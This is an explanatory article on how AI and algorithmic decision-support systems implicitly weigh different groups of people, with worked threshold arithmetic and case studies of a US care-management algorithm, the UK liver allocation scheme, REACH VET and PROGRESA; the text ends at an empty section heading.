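# Revealing how AI decision-support systems weigh different groups of people

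## What it means for a system to weigh groups differently

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends, while a person or an institution formally decides. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, benefit offices to flag claims, lenders to price loans and employers to sort applications. Some are formulas with a few inputs, and others are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can advise on nearly any case a user describes. In both kinds, a recommendation combines an estimate of what will happen to people with a judgement of how much each outcome matters. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces the effort to separate estimates from judgements back to the medical decision analysts of the 1950s, and finds that recent medical AI has mostly left the judgements unstated.

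A group weight is how much a benefit or harm to a member of one group counts relative to the same benefit or harm to a member of another. If villagers have a weight of one half relative to townspeople, preventing two heart attacks in the villages counts as much as preventing one in town. Few institutions would write that number down, but their recommendations can still fit it, often without anyone having chosen it.

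A hypothetical heart clinic runs a prevention programme with 50 places a month and receives 400 referrals. Some patients live in town and others in villages an hour away. Software uses each patient's record to estimate the probability of a heart attack in the next few years. Records rarely contain exactly what the clinic wants to know, so the developers may have trained the software on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as health spending in place of illness. The clinic offers a place to everyone above a decision threshold, the score or probability above which the system recommends action. Offering a place to someone who would have stayed well anyway is a false alarm, and denying one to someone who goes on to have a heart attack is a missed case. The error cost ratio is the number of false alarms the system treats as being as bad as one missed case.

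### From a threshold to a weight

Anyone who knows the threshold can work out the error cost ratio. Let p be the probability that a patient is a true case, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case, where "cost" covers any harm and not only money. Offering a place has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the patient may not have needed it. Withholding the place has an expected cost of p × M. Offering is the better choice when

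(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M, which rearranges to p ≥ F / (F + M).

So the clinic should act when the probability exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed case. Pauker and Kassirer brought this idea into medicine in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. Their model, which *The threshold model revisited* sets out, assigns separate values to treating and not treating a patient who is ill, and to treating and not treating one who is well. The formula still works with four values. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which applies it to software for detecting an irregular heartbeat, defines F as the loss from a false alarm minus the loss from correctly leaving a healthy person alone, and M as the loss from a missed case minus the loss from a case correctly caught.

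Rearranging the rule gives M / F = (1 − t) / t, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, so one missed case is as bad as 9 false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, reach the same figure with the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and so accepts nine unnecessary biopsies. A threshold of 20% gives a ratio of 4, which *Extensions to decision curve analysis* illustrates with a man who would agree to a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but refuse it at any lower risk. The ratio can also be below one. In the main results of *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on software for allocating donated kidneys, a missed case counts as half as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold rises to two thirds.

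Now suppose the clinic offers places to townspeople at a 10% risk of heart attack and to villagers at 20%. These thresholds imply that a missed case is as bad as 9 false alarms in town but only 4 in the villages. If a false alarm is equally bad in both places, a villager's missed heart attack counts 4/9 as much as a townsperson's.

The exact fraction depends slightly on how benefits are counted. With 50 places for 400 referrals, a false alarm does harm mostly by taking a place from another patient, but a true case takes a place too. Counting the programme's full benefit, without subtracting the value of that place, gives 10 and 5 instead of 9 and 4, and a fraction of one half. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) counts this way when it concludes that a treatment benefit 50 times the cost of a blood test justifies screening people at 2% risk.

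The 4/9 is an implied weight, meaning the group weight that would make a system's observed decisions consistent, whether or not anyone chose it. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes how a team at Facebook checked its own systems, recommends working backward from decisions to weights for systems that grew out of "heuristics, inertia, and—potentially—mistakes". The clinic's staff may never have thought about ratios and may have just lowered the cutoff until the programme was full.

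### Written weights, implied weights and accuracy gaps

Someone who complains that the clinic's software is biased against villagers could mean that its formula gives villagers a lower weight, that its decisions imply a lower weight, or that it makes more mistakes about them. People often treat these as the same, but each can occur without the others.

The formula alone does not settle which weight a system's decisions give each group. Suppose villagers are exactly as sick as townspeople, but their records are thin and the software reports half their true risk. The developers notice and double every village score. The decisions now treat both groups equally, with the same cutoff in true risk and the same share of heart attacks missed, even though the code contains a rule that doubles villagers' scores. Real formulas have contained group terms of this sort, and a term added for accuracy can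 still change who gets care. Until 2021, as Yu and colleagues describe, guidelines recommended a race adjustment in the standard estimate of kidney function, which its designers had added to bring the estimate closer to measured function. From 2020, major hospitals challenged the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant.

A system can have an implied group weight even when its software contains none. Suppose the clinic's scores are perfectly accurate for everyone, and village risks run twice as high as town risks. The nurse who makes the offers hesitates to send for people who live an hour away, and in practice passes over villagers below 20% while accepting townspeople at 10%. The clinic still misses the same share of heart attacks in both groups, because the villagers' higher risks put the same share of them above the higher threshold. The implied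 weight is still 4/9, but it results from the software and staff together. Fazelpour (2024) similarly argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that nobody can identify the values at stake from a model's formal properties without looking at how an organisation uses it.

Bakalar and colleagues give a worked example of an accuracy gap that doesn't come from weighing groups unequally. A doctor sorts patients into four bands by their chance of having cancer, and judges a missed cancer four times as bad as needless chemotherapy, for women and men alike. The threshold for giving chemotherapy is therefore a 20% chance of cancer for both.

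| Chance of cancer | Women who have it | Men who have it | Decision at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Do not treat |
| 1 in 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | Do not treat |
| 25% | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 | Treat |
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 3 of 6 | Treat |

The doctor misses 2 of the 9 women with cancer (22%) and 3 of the 7 men (43%). Men fare worse on this measure only because a larger share of their cancers fall in the low-risk bands, where treating everyone would do more harm than good.

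Trying to remove the gap can create an unequal weight where there was none. If the doctor also treats men in the one-in-six band, the share of men's cancers missed falls to 1 in 7. Bakalar and colleagues then infer an error cost ratio of 5 for men and 3 for women, so a missed cancer now counts for more in a man. (Bands this coarse only narrow the ratio to between 3 and 5 for women and between 5 and 9 for men.) They add that the rule is fine if the doctor believes a missed cancer is worse for men, but needs fixing if it came from overestimating men's risk. A gap can also vanish for bad reasons. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) points out that an extreme threshold shrinks the differences between groups by giving everybody the same label.

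### Where a weight can enter

Unequal weights usually come from ordinary design choices. If the target is a proxy that understates a group's need, the software will rank that group too low. Inputs can also be less informative for some groups, as a list of past hospital visits is for patients who live an hour from the hospital. The threshold matters even when nobody thinks about it. *The What-If Tool* (2019) presents a model-probing program whose error cost ratio defaults to 1.0 when the user specifies none. When data on a group is thin, a model tends to apply other people's patterns to it, so one trained mostly on townspeople will tend to apply the town's patterns to villagers. A language model also learns preferences from the people who write sample answers and rank its outputs during training. For the early model InstructGPT, that group was only about 40 contractors, according to Yu and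 colleagues.

### Why leaving the group out does not equalise the weights

Deleting group membership from the inputs is known as fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this remedy as generally insufficient, because other inputs, such as a home address, carry much of the same information. (The fairness literature calls these inputs proxies too, although they stand in for the group and not for the outcome.) The clinic's software can still treat villagers differently based on their postcode, even without a field marked "villager".

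A less familiar problem comes from the information that does disappear. If villagers and townspeople with identical records differ in their actual risk, software that cannot tell them apart gives both the same score, which is wrong for at least one of the groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures this as miscalibration within groups, which is the difference between the two groups' actual outcome rates among people with the same score.

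Diabetes screening shows how far leaving race out of a model can shift the weight given to each group. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than White Americans of the same age and body mass index. Corbett-Davies and colleagues took a model that uses only age and body mass index and applied a cutoff of 1.5% to everyone. That cutoff corresponded to an actual risk of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. Under the threshold rule, a missed case is therefore worth 99 needless tests in a White patient and about 32 in an Asian patient. If a needless blood test is equally unpleasant for both, an Asian patient's missed diabetes counts for roughly a third as much as a White patient's.

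It is hard to guess beforehand which group a system will disadvantage. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender whose model excludes race and gender. The lender withheld its risk score, so they rebuilt a model from the same inputs. The rebuilt model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The lender's returns fit that pattern. It earned 9.1% a year on loans to women against 8.3% on loans to men, and 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other groups. Women paid too much for their actual risk and Black borrowers too little. Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected the errors for every group but raised its overall accuracy only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who tracked only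 overall accuracy would have seen almost no improvement. The correction would also be illegal, since US fair lending law forbids lenders to use those characteristics.

Removing a characteristic from a model does sometimes narrow a difference between groups. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a model that, at a single threshold, detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks and 75.4% of women's. Removing sex from the model cut the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 4 but produced many more false alarms, while separate thresholds for women and men closed the gap. Equal detection, however, is a different goal from equal weights. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that the legal and social benefits of a model blind to race or gender may in some cases outweigh the harm from poorer decisions, and that decisions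 sometimes worsen less than one would expect.

### Why unequal treatment does not prove an unequal weight

A clinic that gives villagers fewer places doesn't necessarily value them less, because groups may differ in risk. Using a diabetes model that includes race and a 1.5% cutoff for everyone, Corbett-Davies and colleagues find that 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans qualify for screening. Screening 75% of each group would require cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. By the threshold rule, a missed case in an Asian patient would then count for less than half as much as one in a White patient. Similarly, Coots and colleagues explain that a lender that approves everyone below a 10% risk of default will generally see different default rates in different groups, because approved borrowers in some groups are further below the cutoff than those in others.

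Thresholds can differ between groups even when the system weighs the groups equally. The calculation that turned thresholds of 10% and 20% into a weight of 4/9 assumed that a false alarm harms a villager no more than a townsperson. If the trip to the clinic costs villagers a day's wages, and a false alarm is therefore 2.25 times as bad for them, then 4 false alarms in the village do as much harm as 9 in town, and the weights are equal. The harm of a missed case can vary as well. In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, the best threshold for acting on a suspected irregular heartbeat falls from 38% to 22% as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, although every patient's stroke counts equally.

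People may also differ in how much they gain. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) points out that a programme that puts the poor first may give them a higher weight, an equal weight if they benefit more, or a lower weight if they benefit much more. The paper estimates the weights implied by the ranking of households in PROGRESA, a Mexican scheme of cash payments to poor households. Indigenous households ranked about 60% higher on the scheme's poverty score, according to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), but they gained so much more from the money that the ranking implied no extra weight for them, and perhaps a slightly lower one. Similarly, if a clinic splits the places in a programme evenly between villagers and townspeople, and villagers gain far less from it, the even split implies a higher weight for villagers.

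## How hidden weights harm people nobody is checking on

A hidden group weight can affect many people before anybody looks for it. The best-documented example comes from American hospitals, many of which run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide whom to offer a place. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who were considerably healthier.

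### A programme that ranked patients by cost

Vendors usually keep such software secret, so outside researchers have to guess how it works. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem by working with a large academic hospital that used the product. They could see the insurance claims that went into each score, the score itself and what happened to the patient afterwards, including diagnoses, laboratory results and bills. They also knew which quantity the developers had trained the software to predict. Their main sample, from 2013 to 2015, had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

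The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the paper estimates that the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

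The developers had left race out of the inputs. The problem was that the software predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 in spending and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient with the same spending as a White patient was usually sicker.

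Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, jobs and childcare keep poorer patients away from care, and that distrust and doctors' biases play a part. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients took up more preventive care when the doctor was Black.

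The gap at the 97th percentile implies a rough weight. If a Black patient with 4.8 conditions gets the same priority as a White patient with 3.8, each of the Black patient's conditions counts about 79% as much. This assumes that the programme should respond to the number of illnesses. A hospital could object that it also wants to save money. The paper calls cost a reasonable target for that purpose, but adds that care-management programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mostly prevent sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, so illness or avoidable hospital spending would also have been a sensible target.

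Even a weight of 79% has a large effect on who gets the few places at the top. To measure this, the researchers compared White patients above the cutoff with Black patients below it and swapped them whenever the Black patient was sicker, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind that result used the illnesses patients actually had in the year being predicted, which no software can know in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the result as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the researchers who ran the simulation also trained three new models on the hospital's data, identical except for the target, and the change was smaller. The table gives the results for the top 3%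 of scores in each model.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. That increase is a better guide to what a hospital could gain by switching targets than the 46.5% figure, which is closer to what it could achieve if it knew exactly how sick each patient would become.

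After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They planned to put an improved predictor into a future version. The paper came out before any such release, so the 84% reduction was measured in a test on records, not in who received care.

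Fixing one product would also leave the rest of the industry unchanged. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this kind and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools.

### Livers and the five-year horizon

Race is among the first things an American auditor would check. The UK's system for allocating donated livers disadvantaged younger adults, a less obvious group.

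Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) has offered livers from donors who died of brain injuries to named patients across the country. For most adults on the waiting list, software computes a Transplant Benefit Score, which is the patient's predicted survival over the next five years with this particular liver minus their predicted survival without it. After the most urgent cases and some other priority groups, the patient with the highest score gets the offer. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS also considered treating the sickest patients first or choosing whoever would live longest after a transplant. The benefit score was meant to be a compromise between these two goals.

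NHS Blood and Transplant's official description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, lists an increase in life-years gained from donated livers among the scheme's expected results. But the score stops counting after five years because, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, the designers lacked longer-term data. A patient who would live another forty years with a new liver gets credit for at most five.

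Researchers measured the effect by modelling scores for 1,808 people, using blood results from Edinburgh's transplant unit and synthetic data for the other inputs. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by UKELD, the standard British measure of liver disease severity, with a median of 56 in both groups. The model behind the score predicted similar survival after a transplant, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Both figures are close to the maximum of 1,826 days, so the model could not have predicted much longer survival for the younger patients. Without a transplant, it predicted 263 days for the older patients and 861 for the younger ones. The median predicted benefit of a transplant was therefore 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger.

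How much this undervalues younger patients depends on how long they would really live. Suppose a transplant adds 25 years to a younger patient's life and 10 years to an older patient's. At the median scores, the younger patient gets credit for 28 days per year gained and the older patient for 132, so a year of life counts about a fifth as much for the younger patient. Someone who thinks livers should go to whoever would otherwise die soonest will reject this calculation, because the model predicts that older patients are in more immediate danger.

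In the Edinburgh modelling, older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely while they were still too well to meet the UK's minimum criteria for a transplant. To reach such a score, many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The American system and the one shared by several European countries favoured neither age group. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues go further in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, saying that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. The Edinburgh figures alone support the claim that younger patients are at a steep disadvantage, but not that any are completely excluded. They also come from one unit, and the waiting-list data behind the score's predictions may be biased.

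The scheme has had real benefits. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after a transplant did not worsen, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Death rates also evened out across age groups. Later years look less impressive. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Livers have also moved from younger recipients to older ones, although the median age of adults joining the list has stayed between 54 and 56.

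Officials re-estimated the score's formulas in October 2022, and in May 2023 they stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. They also adjusted the score after their own monitoring found an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. The five-year limit was still in place in April 2025, when the patient groups asked for more weight on later years.

A formal review followed. A draft from September 2025 linked the long waits of patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a liver disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, to the way the score treats age. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to the draft, endorses a recommendation that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that implementation would come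 next.

### Veterans with a criminal record or a court case

The evidence from the US Veterans Health Administration is weaker because it shows a failure to check, not a harm. Every month, the agency's REACH VET programme uses a model to predict each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. Staff contact the patients in the top 0.1% of risk, about 6,800 a month in 2021.

Veterans involved with the criminal justice system have an unusually high risk of suicide. In 2021, about 150 per 100,000 of those in contact with the Veterans Health Administration's justice programmes died by suicide, compared with about 40 per 100,000 of its other patients, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. Yet REACH VET, the agency's model for predicting suicide risk, had no input for legal involvement. Nobody knew whether it worked better or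 worse for these veterans than for others, so *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* tested this. A follow-up study examined the effect of adding predictors associated with legal trouble.

The model may rate these veterans accurately even without this input, because other entries in their records, such as a diagnosis of addiction, could carry much of the same information. But if it did underrate them, every place they lost on the fixed-size list would go to somebody at lower risk. The gap in suicide rates was so large that the agency had a strong reason to check for this, even if it might find no problem.

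### Why nobody notices

Predictive models are usually tested on whether their predictions come true. The care-management software forecast costs accurately for both Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked only those forecasts would have found almost nothing wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and warn that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the target. The liver scheme also did well on its headline measure, but waiting-list deaths can fall while young patients wait longer.

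Comparing models by overall accuracy doesn't reliably help either. In the table of targets, the model with the fewest Black patients was best at finding expensive patients, and a hospital that cared about its budget could reasonably have picked it. Overall accuracy also gave almost no sign of the online lender's errors described earlier.

People who lose out rarely notice anything to complain about, because nothing changes for them. A sick patient whose score falls just short of the cutoff for a care programme keeps the same doctor and appointments, and may never hear that the programme exists. The same is true of a veteran whom the model fails to flag.

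Patients waiting for a liver at least know that they are waiting, but they cannot tell whether a different rule would have brought an offer sooner. One, who was 39 at transplant, told PSC Support of spending more than three years on the list and becoming too ill to work. The seven patient groups complained that the weight of each factor in the score was unclear, and PSC Support's later response describes patients' "huge anxiety and frustration" at being unable to question their priority. A long wait could be due to a rare blood group, a shortage of donors or the formula, and the formula's effect can be seen only by comparing many patients' records.

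Auditors can compare only the groups that their records identify. Obermeyer and colleagues could study race because patients had reported it to the hospital, but the categories they used did not let them look at people with overlapping racial and ethnic identities. Auditors also have to decide in advance which groups to compare. A check by race and sex would miss a penalty on young transplant patients or on disabled job applicants.

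When a group is small, an auditor may look in the right place and still learn little. In a group of 10,000 patients with a suicide rate of 150 per 100,000 a year, about 15 die by suicide each year. A model that flags one in five of the patients who later die, whatever their group, should flag about three of those 15. An auditor who finds that it flagged only one might suspect a problem, but chance alone would produce one or none about one year in six. Waiting for more deaths would give a clearer answer, but more patients would have died by then. The care-management researchers had an easier job because chronic illness is common and they could count several conditions per person, so a few thousand Black patients were enough to reveal a large difference.

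Using the same model everywhere removes another warning sign. If hospitals chose patients in different ways, someone passed over at one might get help at another, and the contrast could prompt questions. When every hospital ranks patients by expected cost, they tend to pass over the same people, so a hospital that compares itself with its neighbours sees nothing odd. Changing vendors may not help if the new product has the same target. All seven of the UK's transplant centres likewise use the same formula for the liver score.

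### Human deciders hide their weights too

Doctors, loan officers and recruiters also weigh people's interests without writing down how. Yu and colleagues note that value judgements in much of medicine are stated only indirectly. The spending gap behind the care-management software's errors predates the software, and Obermeyer and colleagues suspect that doctors' behaviour helped to create it. Removing the software would therefore leave many hidden weights in place.

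The same study tested how much human judgement helped. Doctors had the final say for many patients, and they saw details from medical records as well as the score. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors were only partly responsible for the result, but they corrected very little of the software's bias.

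Transplant doctors may have done better. The national score does not cover livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets those, and PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients because it let doctors shorten waits that the score had made longer. Going by NHS Blood and Transplant's totals, these livers made up about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. This discretion helped patients whose doctors recognised the problem and acted on it. But there was no written rule to inspect, so a doctor who favoured the wrong patients would have been harder to catch.

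Software has a practical advantage over doctors because researchers can run it again. The care-management researchers gave three models different targets and compared which of the same patients each would have selected. Nobody could get hundreds of doctors to forget their earlier decisions and choose again with a different goal. Correcting the software was also relatively simple, and persuading thousands of doctors to change their habits would take far longer. The 84% reduction came from changing the target, without adding race to the inputs or inventing a new statistical method.

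That advantage depends on access, because outsiders cannot run any of these tests if a vendor hides its software's target and a hospital will not share its outcomes. In that case, the software may be worse than an ordinary doctor, whose patients can at least ask for reasons or go to somebody else. A score can also make an arbitrary choice look like a measurement, which gives staff less reason to question it.

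How quickly the owner acts also matters. A correction to a national formula can reach every patient at once, but an uncorrected error reaches them all too. According to PSC Support, the draft review of the liver scheme found that some changes officials had agreed to went more than five years without being put into effect.

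## Working out the weights from who gets what

In the care-management example, each of a Black patient's illnesses counted about 79% as much as a White patient's. That figure depends on the assumption that a place in the programme helps people in proportion to how many illnesses they have. A better estimate would start from how much each person gains. Björkegren and colleagues, who studied the Mexican cash scheme PROGRESA, developed a method that does this. They estimate each person's gain, compare the gains with the order in which a system ranks people, and find the weights that best explain that order.

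### What a tie implies

Suppose the heart clinic has one place left, and its software gives a townsperson and a villager the same score. The place would give the townsperson 10 more months of healthy life and the villager 12. If equal scores mean equally good uses of the place, 10 times the townsperson's weight must equal 12 times the villager's. The villager's implied weight is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83, of the townsperson's.

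Exact ties are rare, but ordinary rankings also narrow the range. If the software ranks the townsperson above this villager, the villagers' weight is at most 0.83. If it ranks another villager, who would gain 15 months, above the same townsperson, the weight is at least 10/15, or 0.67. Thousands of such comparisons can give a close estimate of the weight.

Economists had already applied this reasoning to income taxes. Suppose a government could tax the rich more to give money to the poor, but because people would respond by earning less, each extra dollar for a poor household would cost rich households $1.50. A government that stops raising taxes at this point is acting as if a dollar for the rich is worth two thirds as much as a dollar for the poor. Bourguignon and Spadaro in 2012 and Hendren in 2020 inferred weights from tax schedules in roughly this way. As Björkegren and colleagues point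 out, this research covers policies that depend only on income before tax and affect only the money people have left to spend. A system that ranks patients or families may use dozens of traits and affect several outcomes.

Other researchers have applied the idea to algorithms. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call implied weights "inverse welfare weights" and use them to formalise one notion of power. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) shows that training a classifier to minimise its errors amounts to maximising social welfare under a particular set of weights on individuals and groups. It also finds that stricter parity requirements can narrow the gap between groups while leaving both worse off.

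### The welfare function

For a single household, the model can be written as

S = w(x) × (b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃ + a)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the gain in social welfare from giving this household the benefit.
- x is the list of the household's traits that may carry a weight, such as its income or ethnicity.
- w(x) is the weight of a household with those traits.
- g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the household's estimated gains in three outcomes, such as spending, health and schooling.
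- b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the outcome weights, or how much a unit of each gain counts.
- a is the value of giving a household the benefit regardless of its effect on those outcomes.

The clinic's tie is the simplest case, with one outcome and a = 0. If a place were also worth 5 months of healthy life to anyone who got it, perhaps through peace of mind, the villager's implied weight would rise from 10/12 (0.83) to 15/17 (0.88). Leaving a benefit out of the measured gains can therefore change the weights researchers infer.

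### Fitting the weights to a ranking

The researchers first estimate the gains, ideally from an experiment that gives the benefit to some people at random. They then look for the values of w, b and a that best explain the system's ranking. No set of values will fit every pair of households, because rankings contain mistakes and the gains are only estimates. The model therefore adds a random error to each household's S and calculates how probable the observed ranking would be.

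It does this one position at a time, as if somebody were picking a team. The first household has to beat all the others, the second has to beat everyone except the first, and so on down the list. The probability that household i comes next is

exp(Sᵢ) / the sum of exp(Sₖ), where k runs over household i and every household ranked below it

Here exp(S) is 2.718 raised to the power S. Multiplying the probabilities for every position gives the probability of the whole ranking, called the likelihood. A computer then searches for the weights that maximize it.

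Suppose a trial set of weights gives three households S values of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that they rank in that order is the chance that the first household comes first (0.67) times the chance that the second comes next (0.73), or about 0.49. The chance of the reverse order is 0.02. If the real ranking were the reverse, the search would reject these weights in favour of others that gave the third household a higher S.

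Separating the group weights from the outcome weights is harder, because a trait such as ethnicity may affect both how much a household gains and how much it counts. The fit needs a trait that changes the gains but gives nobody a reason to value the household more. For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues used details of each household's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. They assumed officials would not have cared about these details.

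With that assumption, two households with the same income, size and ethnicity should have the same weight even if their members' ages differ. If the household that would gain more in spending tends to rank higher, spending must have a positive outcome weight. Researchers can then use the fit to compare households that have similar total gains but different traits, and any remaining difference in rank points to a group weight. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. Researchers who don't want to make one can fix some of the values, for instance by assuming that only health matters, and estimate the rest.

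### What the PROGRESA ranking implied

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. Families had to send their children to school or attend regular medical check-ups, and about 99% complied. Officials randomly selected 320 of the 506 villages in the program's evaluation to join in 1998, and the other 186 waited until 2000. A comparison of the two groups in late 1999 showed that, on average, the money raised household consumption by about 16% and prevented about one sick day a month for every six young children. It had little effect on missed school days.

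The officials who built the poverty score were trying to find poor families, and the group weights were a by-product that they did not set directly. They first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then fitted a formula that predicted this classification from traits such as housing materials, occupation and indigenous language. Community meetings reviewed the resulting lists and changed a few households' status.

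The table below converts the published estimates, which are logarithms, into multipliers. A figure of 0.84 means that a gain to a household with that trait counts 0.84 times as much as the same gain to an otherwise similar household without it. The first column of figures shows the multipliers the fit would give if every household gained equally.

| Trait | 1999 ranking, assuming equal gains | 1999 ranking, using estimated gains | 2003 ranking, using estimated gains | Mexican residents surveyed in 2023 |
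|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Income twice as high | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more household member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head of household ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Accounting for the estimated gains changes the implied weight of indigenous households the most, from nearly twice that of other households to about 16% below it (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% below). The paper reports 17.4%, which is the logarithm read directly as a percentage. When the researchers simulated a ranking that weighted all households equally, indigenous households moved even further up the list.

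The other weights changed less. A household with twice the income of another counted about 12% less, and each additional member raised a household's weight by about 11%. If the head had finished middle school, the household counted roughly half as much. Statistical tests firmly rejected equal weights for all households.

The outcome weights match the scheme's stated aims less closely. Policy documents emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty, yet less than 1% of the scheme's implied value came from its effects on health and schooling. About 45% came from higher consumption, and the remaining 55% from *a*, the value of giving a household the money regardless of its measured effects. Schooling's share is small partly because the payments changed attendance so little. The estimates for both health and schooling are also imprecise.

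Because families chose how to spend the money, the weight on consumption would have been zero if officials had trusted those choices. The value of having more money would have appeared in a instead. The estimate was well above zero, so the ranking favoured families who would consume more of the money, and did so more strongly than the families' own preferences explain. VoxDev suggests that designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children.

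Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, asking them to trade off payments to different kinds of household. They describe the residents' values as similar to those of the 1999 ranking, and the direction is the same for income, household size and schooling, but the sizes can differ greatly. Residents gave a household about 6% less weight if its head had finished middle school, while the ranking implied about 52% less. They also slightly favoured indigenous households. The estimate of how they weighed income was so imprecise that they may not have favoured poorer households at all.

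The scheme's 2003 ranking came closer to the residents' answers on all five traits. Officials had changed the poverty score to give older and smaller households higher priority. The change also raised the implied weight on indigenous households from below that of other households to slightly above it. An official who ran the same calculation on a draft formula could see such side effects before adopting it.

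These weights affect who gets the money much more than they affect average results. Björkegren and colleagues simulated rankings designed to improve only one outcome while helping the same number of households. The ranking for reducing missed school would have cut absences from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month and lowered average consumption by about half a percent. It would also have favoured smaller and richer households, whereas the actual ranking favoured larger and poorer ones. An evaluator who looked only at national averages could easily miss a change that matters a great deal to particular families.

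### How the analyst's choices change the answer

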